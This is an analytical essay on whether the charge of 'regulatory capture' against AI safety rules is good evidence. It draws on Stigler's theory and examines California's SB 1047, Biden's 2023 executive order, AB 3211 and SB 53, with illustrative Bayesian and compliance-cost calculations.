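# "Regulatory capture" as an objection to every AI rule

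## What is regulatory capture, and when does the charge stop being evidence?

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation shifts towards the interests of the regulated industry, or of some firms in it, and away from the public's. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, trucking, airlines and broadcasting. It has become a standard objection to AI safety rules. Opponents of a rule argue that it is, or will become, a way for the largest AI companies to shut out smaller rivals. They said this about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and about SB 1047, a California bill that the largest developers themselves opposed.

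Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander, two bloggers who write about AI risk, are among those who reply that critics make the capture charge whatever a rule says, so the charge is weak evidence about any one rule. This reply could be right even if capture is common. Whether it is right depends on what the charge asserts and how often people also make it against rules that nobody has captured.

### Stigler's theory and a stricter definition

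The usual starting point is *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the University of Chicago economist George Stigler. Its central thesis is that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Readers have identified the article with regulatory capture ever since, although it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

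The argument starts from the government's power to coerce, which companies lack. Established firms with political influence do better to ask for control over who may enter their market than for cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. The established firms tend to get their way because they are few and each has a lot at stake, while consumers are many and each loses only a little. ProMarket (2021) traces this last step to the economist Mancur Olson's work on collective action.

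One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that decided which airlines could fly between American states. Between its creation in 1938 and the time he wrote, the board had not allowed any new trunk airlines (carriers on the main long-distance routes) to start. In 1975 Donald Baker, a Justice Department antitrust official, told a Senate hearing that regulatory agencies, including the board, had generally used their discretion in favour of the firms they were supposed to regulate.

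US airline regulation may be the best case of capture there is. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, consider it the American example that comes closest to meeting their standard of proof, but even here they find the proof that the airlines' deliberate efforts produced the policy "elusive". They define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interest, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore offer an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry deliberately acted to bring this about and plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

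Other definitions require less. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture*, drawing on the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, describes a process in which regulated firms manipulate the authorities that are supposed to supervise them. For AI policy, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) requires that industry influence on policymakers lead to an outcome against the public interest, but doesn't separately require intent. Under all of these definitions, industry influence alone is not capture, since a company can lobby for a good rule.

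Capture also comes in degrees, so proving it doesn't settle whether a rule should be repealed. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the concluding chapter of the same book, express this as an inequality. Let B be a rule's benefits, K its costs, and C the loss that capture causes. Without capture, the rule is worth having if B − K reaches some minimum, η. Capture is "strong" when B − K − C falls below η, and "weak" when it does not. If the minimum is zero, benefits are 100 and costs are 60, capture that wastes 25 leaves a rule worth 15, and repeal would make the public worse off. Capture that wastes 50 leaves a rule worth −10, and the public does better with repeal or a full replacement.

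### How regulation comes to favour some firms

The route that comes up most in AI debates is the fixed cost of compliance. Suppose a rule requires a safety report that costs $1 million to prepare. A developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of it on the report, and a developer with $10 million spends 10%. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains why this burden is hard to shrink: large firms can afford compliance teams, while small ones must pay consultants or build the expertise from scratch. The result is a barrier to entry, a requirement that is harder for new or small firms to meet than for incumbents (firms already established in the market).

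A rule can favour large companies without anyone intending it. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's views on the rule that drug makers must prove new drugs safe and effective. He says the rule may well do good on balance, but large companies bear its cost far more easily than small innovators. He makes the same point about the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer but led many smaller banks to leave the market.

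Legislators can design around the problem, at least partly. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which calls the effect a "compliance moat", proposes requirements that rise with a system's capability, along with free compliance tools and grants for academic and non-profit developers. Many AI rules use a coverage threshold, a level of training compute, training cost or company revenue below which the rule does not apply. Stigler saw that politics can also help small firms. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received import rights equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. He attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in an unregulated market.

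Licensing is a more direct way to keep out competitors, because incumbents only have to persuade the agency to refuse them permission to operate. Stigler reported that American truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new interstate certificates while the number of licensed carriers kept falling, even as the freight they hauled grew immensely. He also reported that federal control over deposit insurance had cut by 60% the rate at which new banks opened.

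A regulator can also lean towards an industry because it depends on that industry for knowledge. Agencies recruit people who understand the technology, and many of those people expect to return to industry jobs. Dal Bó's 2006 review of the research, *Regulatory Capture*, covers this "revolving door" along with lobbying through information and outright pressure. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture*, a short 2026 explainer, argues that the companies best able to advise governments on AI's risks also have the clearest interest in weak rules. But dependence on industry is a poor indicator of capture on its own. Moss and Carpenter cite work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty showing that, where the subject is complex enough, decisions can favour industry even when regulators are pursuing the public interest, because they need what the firms know. The result may still be better for the public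 than a ban or no regulation.

Firms can also capture policy by weakening a rule, depriving its enforcers of resources or blocking the rule altogether, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture". They offer, as a plausible example, two federal banking agencies that declared in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks they supervised. This is preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Carpenter and Moss think industry pressure to shrink regulation is now probably much more common than pressure to expand it. Wei and colleagues observe that most commentators on AI nonetheless use "regulatory capture" only for Stigler's case, in which incumbents back strict rules to keep others out. But a successful campaign to block a rule that would have served the public fits the definition equally well.

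### Motive, effect and drift

"This rule is regulatory capture" can mean that the rule's backers want to shut out rivals (motive), that the rule as written favours incumbents regardless of intent (effect), or that the rule is harmless now but will later be turned to incumbents' advantage (drift). People switch between these claims mid-argument, often without noticing.

A claim about motive needs evidence of what particular firms did, such as which clauses they asked for, what they told legislators in private, and whether they spent lobbying money for or against the bill. That a firm would profit is weak evidence, since some firm profits from almost any rule. Sometimes the text of a rule is itself evidence of who wanted it. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed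 14,000 pounds if they served only one. That distinction has no obvious road-safety reason, and Stigler considered the railways' influence on it "incontrovertible".

A claim about effect, by contrast, requires estimating the cost of compliance for firms of different sizes, checking who falls under the coverage threshold, and, if possible, comparing how many firms entered the market before and after the rule. It doesn't require showing that anyone acted in bad faith. The mistake here is to infer motive from effect, which Stigler recommended when he wrote that scholars should deduce a policy's true aims from its actual results. The economist Roger Noll saw the problem with this. Every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some, along with an organisation that represents them.

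Carpenter and Moss cite a 1992 passage by the economist W. Kip Viscusi as an example of inferring capture without enough evidence. Viscusi wrote that large textile firms had complied with limits on cotton dust and no longer asked for changes, presumably because the cost of complying now kept newcomers out. He may be right, but inertia, public support for the limits, or the general difficulty of changing federal rules would also explain the firms' silence. Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence of capture in another supposedly classic case, the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the broadcast band. The decision suited the existing broadcasters, but listeners and radio manufacturers had supported it too.

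Drift is the hardest of these claims to test because it concerns the future. In a famous 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national railway regulator. He wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more it will come round to the railways' point of view. Later scholars quoted the letter as proof of capture, but as Carpenter and Moss say, it proves only that one interested observer predicted capture. Anyone making a serious claim of drift would look at how much discretion the law gives an agency, who can change its thresholds, how its staff move in and out of industry, and above all how often comparable agencies have drifted.

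People disagree widely about that last figure. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) argues that laws written for a new technology regularly end up entrenching incumbents, that companies such as Google and Facebook will probably shape the rules meant to constrain them, and that courts should mostly apply general law instead. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. Even the standard examples of capture are not clear-cut. Third Bit calls the Minerals Management Service, the offshore drilling regulator that took gifts from oil companies before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, a textbook example. Christopher Carrigan's study of the agency, which Moss and Carpenter summarise, found that pressure to favour industry also came from voters and from legislators who had given the agency conflicting aims.

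Evidence against one of these claims may not answer the others. If the largest companies oppose a bill, that is evidence against the claim about motive. It is much weaker evidence about the bill's effect, and almost no evidence about what an agency will do with the law in ten years.

### A charge that fits every rule

LessWrong's *Fully general counterargument* defines the term as an argument that a person can use to discount any conclusion he or she dislikes. Such an argument works as well against true conclusions as against false ones, so it can't help to tell them apart. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, gave an example in his 2007 essay "Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People". He had told an acquaintance that clever people are often good at arguing themselves out of unwelcome evidence. The next time Yudkowsky said something the man disliked, the man accused him of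 being a sophisticated arguer, without pointing to any flaw in the argument. What the man had learned about bias was true, but he was using it only on other people's conclusions.

Capture theory can be used in the same way. It describes a real phenomenon, and Noll's point means that there is always something to base an accusation on.

Mowshowitz made the general objection in November 2023, while going through public reactions to Biden's executive order. He wrote that someone who responds to every proposal with the same generic reasoning gives no information by reacting. He was responding to a broader libertarian warning about creeping government control, but the same reasoning applies to the charge of capture. He conceded that slippery-slope arguments about regulation are usually valid, and that one may reasonably oppose a rule that does good as written if one expects it to grow into something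 harmful.

How much a charge of capture should change a listener's mind depends on how selectively critics make it. Suppose that, before hearing any charge, a listener gives a rule a 30% chance of being captured. Among 1,000 such rules, 300 are captured and 700 are not. If critics accuse 95% of the captured rules and 90% of the others, they make 285 accurate charges and 630 mistaken ones. The chance that an accused rule is captured is then 285 out of 915, or about 31%, only one percentage point higher than before the charge. If critics instead accuse 80% of the captured rules and 10% of the others, they make 240 accurate charges and 70 mistaken ones, and the chance is 240 out of 310, or about 77%.

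| | Indiscriminate critics | Selective critics |
|---|---|---|
| Captured rules accused | 285 of 300 | 240 of 300 |
| Other rules accused | 630 of 700 | 70 of 700 |
| Chance of capture, given a charge | about 31% | about 77% |
| Chance of capture, given no charge | about 18% | about 9% |

The percentages are illustrative, but the reasoning applies generally. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates of accusation, which is about 1.06 for the indiscriminate critics and 8 for the selective ones. Even ten independent charges from indiscriminate critics would raise the chance of capture only from 30% to about 42%, and ten people repeating one another's charge are far from independent. The indiscriminate critics' silence is stronger evidence than their charges, because on the rare occasions when they let a rule pass, the chance of capture drops from 30% to about 18%.

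There is reason to expect that charges of capture are often mistaken. *Reverse Regulatory Capture* describes industry interests that allege capture to defeat regulation, a tactic that works best on audiences who already distrust large companies. These interests have the same incentive to make the charge whether or not it is true.

An uninformative charge is not evidence for or against capture, so it leaves the listener's estimate at 30%. Someone persuaded by Stigler might start at 70%, and would be right to stay there after hearing such a charge. General arguments about how industries behave belong in that starting estimate, and can't be counted again as new evidence whenever a bill appears. To change the estimate for a particular bill, a critic needs something that would look different if the bill were not captured, such as a clause that only incumbents can satisfy or a record of who asked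 for it.

The same test applies to the people making the reply. A commenter on LessWrong's *List of Fully General Counterarguments* noticed that "that's a fully general counterargument" can itself be used against any objection. A defender of AI rules who says it every time, even to a critic who has just pointed to such a clause, gives no more information than the people they are answering.

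## Was California's SB 1047 an attempt at capture, when the largest developers opposed it?

SB 1047 is a good test case because critics called the bill regulatory capture while several of the largest AI developers were trying to stop it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed a heavily amended version that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Because the bill never took effect, nobody can observe which firms it would have helped or harmed. The evidence is its text, the record of what each party asked for, and estimates of what compliance would have cost.

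### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered a version of such a model that a developer had fine-tuned (trained further on new data), if this took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Developers who stayed below these thresholds had no safety duties under the bill.

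Before a developer trained a covered model, SB 1047 required it to secure the model against theft, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and write a safety plan. The plan had to explain how the developer would test for and prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The developer had to follow the plan and publish it, with redactions for information such as trade secrets. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it had to report any safety incident to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

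The bill held developers throughout to a standard of "reasonable care", the ordinary test in negligence law. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation, but could seek fines from a developer for breaking the safety rules only if the violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. Those fines could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The bill also protected employees from retaliation if they told the state about violations or serious risks.

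Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that the bill had no licensing regime. Companies would not have needed an agency's permission to train a model, so the bill lacked the tool that Stigler's truckers and banks had found most useful for keeping out newcomers.

### Who stood where

Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with their concerns. According to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint, Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development, and OpenAI said the bill created legal uncertainty and that regulation was a job for the federal government. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, written after the main August amendments, also lists Amazon as an opponent. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building its own large models, endorsed the bill.

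Anthropic changed its position over the summer. It first sent a "Support if Amended" letter proposing changes, and the Assembly Appropriations Committee adopted many of them but not all. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version it had suggested. It believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but it was not certain of this and still found some parts concerning or ambiguous. Scott Alexander later wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that Anthropic came out in support, which is a firmer position than the one in the letter.

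The most visible opponent was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Mowshowitz names it and Meta as leaders of a well-funded campaign that he accuses of knowingly spreading false information. Alexander also calls the firm's campaign dishonest, but thinks another opponent may have had more political influence.

The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) records that the Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by 30 to 9, according to the official history reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Senate had passed a stricter version in May by 32 to 1, so opposition there grew even though the requirements had been loosened.

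### Did the largest companies want it?

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, collects statements against the bill on a campaign page titled *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. In one, the group Freedom with AI says the bill targets open-source developers and calls it "a play for regulatory capture by the big corps". This is a claim about motive, and the supposed beneficiaries are the leading companies that keep their models' parameters private.

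The Chamber argues that the bill's effect was to give the largest companies an unfair advantage, because it treated new frontier models more strictly than the "derivative" models that large companies prefer. Its page describes an earlier draft, which still had a perjury clause that later amendments removed. In the final bill, at least, the distinction helped small firms, because the original developer of a covered model remained responsible when a start-up spent less than $10 million fine-tuning it.

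Mowshowitz lists "SB 1047 Favors 'Big Tech' over 'Little Tech'" as a false claim. He replies that the bill "literally applies to Big Tech and not to Little Tech", and that Amazon, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Alexander makes the second point more triumphantly, writing that many critics had called the bill a Trojan horse for the big AI companies, and that three of the biggest then proved them wrong by opposing it. He doesn't think any of these critics changed their minds or even stopped making the argument.

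That last remark is Alexander's impression, since he did not go back and count. If he is right, these critics were behaving like the indiscriminate accusers described in the previous section. Open opposition from OpenAI and Google should have made people less confident that closed-model companies were behind the bill.

The bill's sponsors and its plan for public computing are also evidence against a hidden corporate author. The bill had three co-sponsors, none of them an AI developer: the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group; and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit. Economic Security Project Action contributed the idea for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would have given academics and others an alternative to raising venture capital. An incumbent trying to keep out rivals would have had little reason to want CalCompute,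 although the cluster depended on the legislature funding it.

xAI is a better place to start looking for a company's influence on the bill. Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, was also a safety adviser to xAI. Alexander reports that Hendrycks gave away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after critics called it a conflict of interest. His role at xAI deserved scrutiny, but it doesn't show that the company shaped the text. The bill would also have required the same audits and published plans from xAI as from Google for any model above its thresholds.

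Anthropic's influence on the text is much better documented. Mowshowitz writes that it was behind many of the final committee amendments. But the main changes at that stage loosened the bill. They replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard with "reasonable care", removed the penalty of perjury, and limited large fines to cases of harm or imminent risk. A company using regulation to exclude competitors would want requirements that competitors struggle to meet. If Anthropic's requests were capture at all, they were closer to the corrosive kind, in which industry weakens a rule. Even that charge would need evidence that the stricter version was better for the public. Mowshowitz, who wanted a strong bill, considered several of the changes clear improvements.

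### The cost of an audit

Opposition from large companies is weaker evidence about the bill's effect on competition. The yearly audit is the natural requirement to examine for that effect, since Mowshowitz identifies it as the first that might reasonably be said to impose real and otherwise unnecessary costs. He had set up a prediction market on its price, which gave an 81% chance that an audit would be available for less than $500,000 if the bill became law. He admits that very few people traded in it, so the figure is little more than an informed guess.

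Taking $500,000 as the price, the burden falls steeply as the training run gets larger:

| Compute cost of the training run | One audit as a share of that cost | Would the bill have required it? |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 10% | No |
| $100 million | 0.5% | Only above this amount |
| $1 billion | 0.05% | Yes |

Without a coverage threshold, SB 1047 would have been a good example of the fixed-cost route to capture. Relative to the cost of its model, a developer with a $5 million model would have paid 200 times as much for compliance as one with a $1 billion model. The threshold exempted the firms that this cost would have burdened most.

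Audits would have recurred every year, however, and three at $500,000 each would have cost 1.5% of a $100 million training run, somewhat more than the 1% that Mowshowitz thought the total was highly unlikely to exceed. Developers would also have had to pay for security, testing, legal advice and the annual compliance statement, which the audit price does not include. If all of this came to $5 million a year (a figure chosen only for illustration), a company at the threshold would pay 5% of its training cost annually and a company with a $1 billion model 0.5%. The fines, at least, would not have weighed more heavily on smaller developers, because the maximum fine rose in proportion to the cost of training.

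### What the reply leaves open

An incumbent can oppose a rule that improves its position against rivals. Suppose a rule costs a large developer $5 million a year in compliance but deters a competitor whose absence is worth $3 million a year to that developer. The developer would be $2 million a year worse off, so it fights the bill, even though it would face less competition if the bill passed. It might also hope for a federal rule that suits it better. Alexander's argument therefore counts against the claim of a corporate plot, but the bill could still have created a barrier to entry.

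The argument from coverage also has a gap. Mowshowitz says the bill would have had no direct impact on startups, except for a handful seeking to train models that cost more than $100 million. But that handful matters most for competition at the frontier. The thousands of exempt companies mostly build on frontier models or make smaller ones, while a firm hoping to challenge OpenAI or Google directly would have had to cross the threshold and take on all the duties at once. The threshold also depended on the cost of computing, so a well-funded young company with no profits would have counted as "Big Tech", while a giant company that trained no large models would not.

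How much this would have mattered depends on the other costs of entry. Computing is a far larger barrier than the safety plan, and a challenger that has raised $100 million for a single training run is unlikely to give up because compliance adds 0.5%, or even 5%. A serious argument that SB 1047 would have protected incumbents would need evidence either that compliance costs were much higher than anyone has shown, or that the bill would have protected them in some other way.

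Mowshowitz concedes that one such route exists. Meta had been releasing its Llama models with open weights, so anyone could download, run and modify them, and small firms could build products on them without paying a closed developer. Under the bill, Meta would have remained responsible for harms that its failure to take reasonable care had caused or materially enabled, including through versions that others had cheaply fine-tuned. If Meta decided that it could not meet that standard for some future model, it might keep the weights private. Small companies would then lose a free input, and closed developers would gain customers. This is the version of Freedom with AI's complaint that is compatible with OpenAI and Google's opposition, since it doesn't assume that either company wanted the bill.

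The final text contained several protections for open releases. The shutdown duty applied only to copies that the developer controlled, so the common claim that the bill banned open-weight models was wrong. The bill excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and responsibility passed to anyone whose fine-tuning exceeded the thresholds. Mowshowitz accepts that the bill might still have prevented some releases. He thinks a company should not release a model if doing so would negligently risk a catastrophe, and he adds that negligence law already exposes the company to lawsuits if it does.

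His answer is persuasive for models that really are that dangerous. It is weaker for safe models that a cautious legal department might hold back anyway, since, as he says, reasonable care means whatever judges and juries decide it means. He also argues that the bill would have made negligence easier to prove, by putting safety plans on record and letting the attorney general sue, which implies that it would have added to the existing legal risk. The main open question about the bill's effect on smaller firms is whether that added risk would have changed Meta's decisions. Even if it had, lawmakers might have accepted some loss of competition in exchange for safety, and that trade-off isn't capture unless industry pushed them into it.

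### Dean Ball and the regulator that disappeared

Dean Ball, then a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, worried about what would happen after the bill passed. Earlier drafts would have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office to oversee the law. Ball and the economist Tyler Cowen were among those who warned, in Mowshowitz's summary, that regulators look for things to regulate and end up doing much more than their original job.

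This claim is about how the division's remit would expand over time. Officials would take the blame for a disaster involving a model they had left alone, but would get little credit for useful products they had allowed. Legislators under pressure about deepfakes or lost jobs would find it convenient to hand those problems to the division, which would already employ AI specialists. An early version of SB 1047 also let the division charge fees, which could have given it a financial interest in having more to oversee. As its remit grew, large companies would gain more from influencing it.

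Mowshowitz agreed that regulators have sometimes expanded in this way. But by the time he wrote his guide, the legislature had removed the division, a change Anthropic had also requested, so he classed the objection as moot. The amended bill sent most of the reports intended for the division to the attorney general instead.

"Moot" is slightly too strong, because the final bill still created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The board would have approved yearly updates to the computing thresholds and the binding rules for audits, so audits could have become more demanding over time. One seat would have been reserved for the AI industry and another for the open-source community. Members could not have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, when appointed or while serving, but the rule did not cover later jobs.

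The board could not extend the law to small developers. To be covered, a model had to pass both the computing threshold and the dollar threshold, and only the legislature could change the $100 million and $10 million figures, apart from adjustments for inflation. Many people seem not to have known this. Mowshowitz mentions an informal survey, which he heard about second-hand, in which only about a quarter of respondents were confident that the $100 million threshold could not be lowered. The fear that officials would gradually bring start-ups under the law was therefore mistaken, though a future legislature could have amended it to do so, as it could any law.

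Ball's objection was nonetheless informative, because it concerned a particular institution and became much weaker when that institution was dropped. He was also more selective than many critics. Mowshowitz credits him with raising the alarm about AB 3211, another California bill of that year, aimed at deepfakes. Mowshowitz thought it would do far more harm than SB 1047, yet it had caused no uproar until Ball wrote about it.

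### The veto

Newsom (2024) did not cite capture in his veto message. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill for taking no account of whether a system was used in high-risk settings, and for holding large systems to strict standards even for basic functions. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

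His first objection conflicts with the capture charge, because the threshold he criticised exempted small developers. A bill rewritten to include them could have imposed the $500,000 audit on the company with the $5 million model.

Alexander did not believe Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047. He argued that practically nobody opposed the bill for regulating too few models, and suspected that Newsom was returning a favor to wealthy technology investors. He most suspected Ron Conway, who had donated $200,000 to help Newsom defeat the 2021 recall campaign and had apparently lobbied against the bill. If donors did persuade a governor to veto a law that would have served the public, that would be corrosive capture.

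The evidence for this is thin, however. Alexander's account relies on anonymous sources from the bill's side, and he says he doesn't fully understand why Conway opposed it. He also cites a poll, with wording agreed by supporters and opponents, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%. That shows the veto was unpopular, but not who caused it. Inferring a corrupt bargain from a donation and a convenient outcome repeats the weak reasoning of the bill's critics, who inferred a corporate plot from its possible effects.

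After the veto, Ball proposed that the two sides split SB 1047 into smaller pieces and work seriously on one of them: audits for frontier models, protection for whistleblowers, or transparency requirements. In 2025 California passed a narrower law, SB 53, that covers whistleblower protection and transparency.

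## Is the charge made against AI rules whatever they contain?

It takes more than one bill to show that critics allege capture whatever a rule says. If they do, they should make the charge against both mild and strict rules, against rules that burden small firms and rules that exempt them, and whether or not the largest developers support the rule. The measures below differ in all these ways. The last column reflects prominent commentary because nobody has counted every reaction.

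| Measure | Main demand | Who it covers | Largest developers | Capture charge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Report large training runs | Models above 10^26 operations | Critics said they had shaped it | Yes |
| California's AB 3211, 2024 (original text) | Watermark AI output | Developers of any size | OpenAI backed the bill | Little |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Mainly companies with over $500 million in revenue | Anthropic backed both | Yes, against Anthropic |
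| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Testing, outside evaluation, government power to block a release | Models above 10^25 operations from companies with large revenue or research budgets | Anthropic wrote it | Yes, against Anthropic |
| Trump's executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary government access before release | Models that a classified test picks out | Most seemed to support it | Little |

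### Biden's order of October 2023

Biden's order required developers to report to the government on any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. The order created no licences, and most of its other provisions required federal agencies to write reports and guidance.

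Steven Sinofsky (2023), a former Microsoft executive, called the executive order "a clear case of regulatory capture" in *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*. He wrote that he had no idea where the order's numbers came from, but thought it a good guess that the 10^26 figure came from people who had testified before Congress and knew it would not interfere with their own plans. He also counted 29 senior officials with some role under the order and argued that only the largest companies could deal with so many departments.

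The order mostly required those 29 officials to write reports. It did not require a start-up to satisfy all of them, which would have made the second argument serious. A developer below the threshold had no training run to report. For a developer above it, a report that cost $100,000 to prepare (an illustrative figure) would add 0.1% to the cost of a $100 million training run.

Sinofsky saw an advantage for incumbents even in parts of the order he liked. He welcomed the section that made it easier for AI workers to immigrate, but argued that large companies would be better at writing job descriptions to fit it. He may be right, but large companies have the same advantage with almost any paperwork.

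Critics also called the duty to report computing clusters regulatory capture, arguing that it raised costs for anyone running a large data centre. But a cluster needed tens of thousands of Nvidia's best chips to reach the reporting threshold, so the duty didn't apply to most small firms.

Other people who disliked regulation, or worried about the power of large companies, did not react this way. Bindu Reddy, chief executive of the start-up Abacus.AI, called the order "a bit ridiculous" but expected it to make no difference in the near term, and thought if anything it wasn't good for OpenAI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who favour openness in AI, judged the order good news on balance and noted that it required no licences.

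Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, made a better argument against the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold set at a fixed number of operations will eventually cover small companies that have no compliance staff. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million at first and the price halves every two years, the same training run costs $12.5 million after six years. Ng accepted that the order was not yet stifling start-ups, but he thought it was a step in that direction and expected lobbyists to help shape what came next. Legislators can address the effect of falling computing prices by adding a financial threshold. SB 1047 had a dollar threshold as well as a computing one, and SB 53 has a revenue threshold.

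### The bill that few people noticed

AB 3211, by the California assemblymember Buffy Wicks, aimed to help people tell AI-generated content from human work. Its original text looks much more like capture than Biden's order does, at least in its effect. Ball (2024) points out in *California's Other Big AI Bill* that it had no threshold to protect start-ups, so a graduate student with a small model for predicting DNA sequences would have had the same duties as a trillion-dollar company. Every developer would have had to put "maximally indelible" watermarks in its model's output, keep a public database of digital fingerprints for outputs that people might take for human work, and send a yearly risk report to an auditor.

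Under California's AB 3211, a developer could keep an existing, unwatermarked model on the market only by building a detector that recognised its output with 99% accuracy, or by proving that nobody could mistake the output for human work. Mowshowitz (2024), in *RTFB California's AB 3211*, concluded that this would ban every existing text or image model worth using, since nobody knew how to build such a detector. The maximum fine was $1 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever was greater, so a company with $2 million in revenue could lose half of it, while a very large company could lose at most 5%.

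Open-weight models would have fared worst, because anyone who can modify a model can remove its watermarking. An official California Assembly analysis of one version lists a ban on distributing open-source systems whose watermarking can be removed. Closed developers would no longer have had to compete with free models.

The Assembly passed AB 3211 unanimously. Ball called it "under-discussed" and partly blamed himself, since he had written at length about SB 1047 and ignored the other bills. He attacked the bill for bad drafting and for the burden it placed on developers, but he did not call it regulatory capture.

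The largest developers' position makes the silence odder. ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules* (2024) reports that AI firms backed AB 3211, the watermarking bill, and that SB 1047, the safety bill, was less popular with them. OpenAI supported the first and opposed the second. It had also been holding back a text watermarking system that it rated as 99.9% effective, and Mowshowitz knew of no other company that had anything similar. After he learned of OpenAI's support for AB 3211, he named capture as one possible reason, along with a wish to head off other bills and a sincere belief that the bill was a good idea.

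This falls well short of proof. By late August 2024, amendments had dropped text from the bill's coverage, which removed the advantage OpenAI's system would have given the company. Mowshowitz could not establish whether OpenAI had offered its support before or after that change. The bill is now defunct, according to AGORA's *California AB 3211 (Digital Content Provenance Standards)*. Still, AB 3211 was an easier place than SB 1047 to find clauses that small firms could not meet and a large company that wanted the bill.

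### Sacks against Anthropic

Alexander and Mowshowitz could answer the capture charge against SB 1047 by pointing out that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. That reply is not enough for SB 53, which Anthropic openly supported in 2025.

The suspicion predated the bill. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* (2026). On 14 October, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI and crypto adviser, wrote that Anthropic was pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). He was replying to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had described AI as a "real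 and mysterious creature". The Decoder links the charge to Anthropic's support for SB 53 and to Sacks's claim that the company's warnings were undermining start-ups.

*Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Sacks's colleague Sriram Krishnan, who instead accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. Advocacy groups winning a law is not capture, because capture requires the regulated industry itself to skew the law.

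Sacks's charge is about motive, and the evidence on motive is mostly people's impressions. Clark urged caution, arguing that developers "are growing extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand". Albergotti (2025), who has long experience of corporate spin, judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "aren't faking it". The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm had put money into Anthropic, called it "one of the good guys". The law's effect on rivals depends on its thresholds, however sincere its backers are.

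SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, says it exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption. The exemption is slightly narrower than he describes, because a smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must still publish a basic report on it and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

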